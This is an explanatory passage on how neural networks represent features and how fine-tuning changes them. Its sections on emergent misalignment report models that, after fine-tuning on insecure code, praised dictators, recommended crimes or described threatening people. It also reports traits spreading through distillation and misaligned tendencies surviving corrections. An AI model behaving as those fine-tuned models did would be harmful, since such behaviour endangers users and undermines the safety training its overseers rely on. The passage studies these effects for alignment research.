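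Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar representations in the vision model, then the ten captions nearest to its own in the language model. The score, called mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of the ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten nearest. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better scored higher on this and other measures of similarity.

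*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this rise comes from size alone. Measures that compare the similarities among all the examples at once, such as centred kernel alignment, give clearly positive scores even to random, unrelated data when layers are wide and there are only 1,024 examples. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and more pairs allow a higher best score by chance.

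To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what chance can produce. They set the 95th percentile of these scores, τ, as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

After the correction, the correlation between alignment and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear kernel alignment but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. The models increasingly agreed on which examples are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

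*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the neighbour result. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles, and two models can agree on those for lack of alternatives. With millions of pictures, a vision model may pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million examples, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed about as similar. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbours compared were always the nearest 1% of the data. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange examples differently within them. They also found that, in recent models, agreement levels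 off as language ability improves.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply to Gröger and colleagues in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, arguing that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They connected all the examples in each model by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two models share. After the same correction, the score was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally rose with model size. It also correlated at 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours. Some of that correlation is built in, because the set includes every example's link to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the links.

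You et al. then required the lengths of shared links to match. At a setting where a mismatch of a tenth reduces a link's weight to 39%, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their earlier values. A stricter test has to lower the scores, but under stricter settings the rise in scores with model size also flattened. They used the same 1,024 pairs as Huh et al., so the objection about small samples still applies.

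Even full agreement between networks' representations would not show that the targets determine them. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) presents a solvable model, based on deep linear networks, in which representations can agree perfectly even though most of the lowest-loss weights do not produce this agreement. The agreement there has to come from which of the lowest-loss solutions training reaches.

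### What agreement says about use

Similarity scores mostly reflect strong features, so they can misrepresent what networks compute. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on different pairs of features. By these scores, some networks that computed parities were more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to other networks trained on the same parities. In their 2025 paper, they mention two possible reasons why representations still often agree across systems. The systems may share mainly the easiest features, whether or not these matter most to their computations, or learning may be able to reach only certain representations. The finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

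*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that measures based on how activities vary together cannot determine what a representation is about. Even if two networks trained on the teacher's box represented exactly the same objects as similar, comparing them would not show whether either network encodes "round" or "red", because the round objects in the box are also the red ones. The paper calls for an analysis based on tasks instead.

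Like probes, measures of variance, new heads and similarity scores leave the original computation unchanged, so they cannot show which features it uses. Changing the input, as Kirichenko and colleagues did when they removed the backgrounds, shows whether the output depends on a feature, but not where the network represents it. Editing the hidden activities can also show which pattern of activity carries the feature.

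Such an edit can disturb other features if it is far larger than any natural variation, as extreme changes along the hard direction did in the parity network. A strong edit can also overwhelm other features that normally contribute, so that researchers mistake one mechanism for the only one. Researchers usually choose what to edit by looking for strong or easily decoded patterns, so they may never test weak features. In the parity network, the second output would have revealed that something was missing, but researchers can't make the same check on a large language model because nobody has a complete list of what it computes.

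## Correcting a model that is already trained

Suppose the teacher finds that her network relies on colour. She can train it further on new examples, such as blue balls with a target of 1 and red cubes with a target of 0. Companies use this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, to adapt large language models to particular jobs and to correct their behaviour. The loss and the weight updates work as before, but the error signals now reach hidden units that already respond to features. If the hidden layer encodes both shape and colour, the network can fit the new targets by giving shape more weight and colour less. If the teacher wanted the network to identify shiny objects instead, and nothing in the hidden layer encoded shine, training would have to build that feature.

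The two cases can be roughly compared using the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which a feature's link to the output has strength pq, where p is how strongly the encoder represents the feature and q is how strongly the head uses it. Suppose the new targets require a strength of 1 but the link starts at 0.001, either because both layers are weak or because the encoder represents the feature fully and the head barely uses it.

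| | Feature nearly absent | Feature present but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder strength p, before and after | 0.03 → 1 | 1 → 1.27 |
| Head strength q, before and after | 0.03 → 1 | 0.001 → 0.79 |
| Time until the link is half learned | 3.45τ | 0.60τ |

The network learns to use the existing feature nearly six times as fast, and the encoder changes little. The existing feature will also hinder the learning of any missing feature that predicts the new targets equally well, an effect called gradient starvation.

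### How one correction spreads

An update on one example also changes the model's predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. If x is the example that training corrects and x′ is any other input, then for a small step

change in log probabilities on x′ ≈ −ε × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x)

G(x), the error signal at the output scores for x, is the predicted probabilities minus the target. K(x′, x) is the neural tangent kernel, now with an entry for each pair of scores, and measures how much a correction on x changes the scores for x′. A(x′) converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. The target appears only in G. The kernel depends on the model's current weights, so the same correction on x can change the scores for x′ differently in two models.

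Suppose a classifier has the classes 4, 9 and 1, and gives an image of a 4 the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then G is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Assume for simplicity that correcting a class's score on this image affects only the same class's score on other images, and that ε times K is 0.2 for a similar-looking image of a 9. The correction changes that image's scores by 0.1, −0.06 and −0.04. If its probabilities were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability of "4" rises to about 0.23 and that of "9" falls to about 0.68, even though the image shows a 9. The scores of an image that the model represents very differently would hardly change. Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits, where images of a 4 received a higher probability of being a 9.

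Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and tracked the probabilities the models assigned to these and other responses. The trained response became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of it became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the error shrank, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and the trained response took a growing share. Random strings of words only became less likely. But responses to other prompts in the training set kept becoming more likely, even though they answered the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest this explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with material from the answer to another.

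Training against a bad response can also make other responses less likely. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and a step of size 1 penalises the third. Each score rises by the response's current probability, and the third score also falls by 1. The new probabilities are about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.002. The second response has lost two fifths of its probability, although the step penalised only the third. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They observed it in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Over eight passes through the data, the average log probability of the continuation that the model already favoured rose from −113 to −63, while almost all the other responses they tracked became less likely.

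This analysis assumes only that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable, which is a weaker condition than fully lazy training. Ren and Sutherland say they checked this assumption on digits and on language models. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also adopts it. Together with the evidence that Simon and colleagues cite for nearly linear fine-tuning, this suggests that much of a correction's effect depends on the model before the correction.

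### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task changed its behavior far beyond that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that already had safety training, to write insecure code, and then asked it about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

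A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how acceptable its content was) and for coherence. In the version of the test Nadaf describes, an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had chosen for their interesting results, and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

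As a control, Betley and colleagues used the same vulnerable code but had the user request it for a security course. Models fine-tuned on that version showed little of the broad misalignment. The target code was nearly identical in both data sets, so it cannot explain the result alone. The requests differed, which changed what the code implied about whoever supplied it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey in which experts found the broad misalignment highly unexpected.

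The effect is also uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code and had them complete 240 sentences. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both of two runs. Three others showed a significant increase in one run. The control also failed in Nadaf's 14-billion-weight model, where 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

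Some of the reported behaviour may come from superficial properties of the data. In experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently. The researchers traced this to differences in response length. When they equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially with the judge and the threshold, even for identical answers.

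### A general change that fits narrow data

Every example in the insecure-code data is about code, so the targets do not distinguish "be harmful" from "be harmful when writing code", just as nothing in the teacher's box distinguished "red" from "round and red". Adding the condition about code would not lower the loss on any training example, and a model that already has a general feature for harmful behaviour can use that feature more.

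This argument shows that the broad solution is possible, but not that it is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues which found that it is easier, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run had a clearly better alignment score at a similar or lower training loss, and misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. They varied only the schedule, however, so a narrower solution may still exist.

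Other researchers have looked for the general feature inside the model. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* lists two such studies. One group concluded that models adopt misaligned personas during fine-tuning and found directions in the models' activations that can reduce the effect. The other found an "evil persona" feature that is strongly active in misaligned models.

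Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in hidden activity reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that captured most of this difference. The overlap between areas averaged 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap and random directions would score 0.0008.

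Nadaf then intervened on these directions:

- Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the hidden activities throughout training, the rate was 0%, while removing equally many random directions made no difference.
- Adding activity along the directions to the original model, without any harmful fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

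The second intervention is good evidence that the original model already contained something that could produce broad misalignment. The first is harder to interpret. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result does not show that the model could have learned to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that a change as small as a single rank-1 adapter can also produce the effect. Such an adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds uvᵀ to one weight matrix, where u and v are lists of numbers. It computes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs, multiplies a fixed pattern by that sum, and adds the result to the layer's outputs. This limits its ability to build new features, so the rest of the model must already respond to the added pattern in many contexts.

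Schreiber and Goldstein's results on timing show that a model can learn the narrow skill without the broad change. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping training early would have avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. The broad solution may therefore be easier only as a way to lower the loss further once the model can do the task.

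The change may also begin before it appears in the model's answers. Nadaf calculated how the first update would shift the model's preference between a misaligned and an aligned answer to unrelated prompts. For the same code, the shift towards the misaligned answer was larger on 69% of prompts when the educational purpose was left out, though on average by only about 7%. A first update on harmless chat caused a larger shift than either, so only the comparison on identical code is informative. The calculated shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes over up to 375 steps. This is consistent with fine-tuning being nearly linear, but the calculation mostly predicted which prompts were easy to shift, not which training data would do more harm.

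### The same examples in a different model

If a correction works through existing features, its effect should depend on the model's history. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task without a system prompt (the instructions developers place before a conversation) can make later fine-tuning under a particular system prompt carry over more widely to other contexts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were initially better aligned deteriorated more on insecure code, even after allowing for size.

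In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even though the outputs do not mention them. Schreiber and Goldstein cite this finding as evidence that misalignment can spread through distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another.

A short calculation shows how this can happen if the two models start from the same weights. Suppose a small gradient step on some trait changes the weights of the first model, the source, by d. On any input x, its output then differs from that of the unchanged student by about ∇f(x) · d. Training the student to copy this output, with a squared loss, changes the student's weights by

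Δ = ε (∇f(x) · d) ∇f(x)

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · d = ε (∇f(x) · d)²

A square cannot be negative, so for small steps the student's weights never move against the source's change, whatever x is about. Since d pointed in the direction that lowers the loss on the trait, copying the source on x lowers the student's loss on the trait or leaves it the same, even if every mention of the trait is deleted from the data.

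If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs no longer equals ∇f(x) · d, and the argument fails. A model with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates this. The trait is an output of 1 on the input (2, 1). The source starts with both weights at zero, learns the trait, and then outputs 0.4 on the input (1, 0). Two students then train only on (1, 0), with 0.4 as their target.

| Model | Weights before | Output on (2, 1) before | Weights after | Output on (2, 1) after |
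|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4, 0.2 | 1 |
| Student with the same start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.8 |
| Student with a different start | 0.6, −1.2 | 0 | 0.4, −1.2 | −0.4 |

Neither student had the trait before training. The same example gave one student most of the trait and moved the other away from it. The calculation shows that one cannot always judge an example's effect from its content, though it covers only small steps, and a large model could behave differently over a long run.

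This possibility complicates research on emergent misalignment, because language models wrote many of the narrow data sets. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues therefore added human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, and training on the lowest-voted caused more. The effect therefore does not require hidden signals from another model. The result for the highest-voted answers also suggests that part of the effect occurs because further training weakens earlier safety training, which can happen even with good examples.

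### What a correction leaves behind

Fine-tuning can also make a network fail at tasks it had already learned. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) separates the loss of accuracy at the output from the loss of information in the hidden layer. To measure the loss of information, they train a new linear probe on the old tasks. In one experiment, they divided CIFAR-100 into four tasks and trained a network on them in turn, mixing in 5% of the images from earlier tasks. The representation passed through a layer of ten units before the head. The table shows the accuracy lost on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

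| What each new task added | Lost at the output | Lost in the features |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, same head | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| New kinds of images, same classes | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| New classes, separate head | 18.5 | 14.9 |

When the network learned new classes with the same head, the probe lost only half as much accuracy as the output did. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the features barely degraded, even with very few stored images.

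Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to neural collapse. The hidden layer maps the few stored images of an old class to nearly the same point, while the other images of that class stay spread out. Many different heads can then classify the stored images perfectly, but most of these heads put the boundary in the wrong place for the other images. Storing a few images therefore protects the features much better than it protects the head.

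The theory predicts that if no images are stored, the remaining information about old classes ends up in directions that the new task does not use. Error signals no longer change it there, and weight decay multiplies the average activity of an old class by 1 − ελ at each step, where ε is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the values used for some of the networks, this activity would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

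Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe which losses a new head could repair. They treat each feature as a direction φ in the space of activities and measure how much of that space it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

Two features at right angles each have a capacity C of 1. If training rotates both by 90°, C is still 1, but a head that reads the first feature along its old direction no longer detects it. Retraining the head fully restores the readout. If the two features instead move to 60° apart, C falls to 0.8 for both, and if the first also shrinks to half its length, its C falls to 0.5. A linear readout of the first feature then picks up interference from the second, and no later layer can recover the lost capacity. In the simplified model, features that are inactive in the new task get no correction. The worst damage occurs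 when both tasks use a feature but need it to have opposite effects.

A desired correction can leave old features in place in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein describe an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which a change to the training data reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and all left the misaligned tendency in place. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the pattern formed again within the directions Nadaf had cleared. Good behaviour after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents what produced the bad behaviour.

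### When fine-tuning changes the features

Fine-tuning sometimes changes the encoder, as the 26-point drop in probe accuracy shows. It also made the force of gravity almost unreadable in the orbit network that Internò and colleagues probed. Such losses are easier to demonstrate than gains, because to show that fine-tuning has built a feature, researchers must first show that the original network lacked it, and a failed probe does not prove that.

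The best evidence that some corrections require new features comes from cases where reweighting existing ones is not enough. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture, training a new head achieved far less than training a whole network on images with altered textures. Gradient starvation also suggests that networks learn new features when the existing ones leave some error and training continues for long enough. Small data sets and early stopping should therefore favour reweighting, though nobody has established where the boundary between reweighting and learning new features lies in large language models.

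Researchers disagree about what changes inside a model when it develops emergent misalignment. Nadaf's experiments favour the explanation that the model uses an existing persona. Schreiber and Goldstein think their results fit better with earlier alignment eroding than with anything new forming. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect, and suggests that part of it may not be a lasting change in representations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's hidden activations on a question before fine-tuning predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions afterwards. The rest may come from the training data, noise in the scores, or features that fine-tuning changed.
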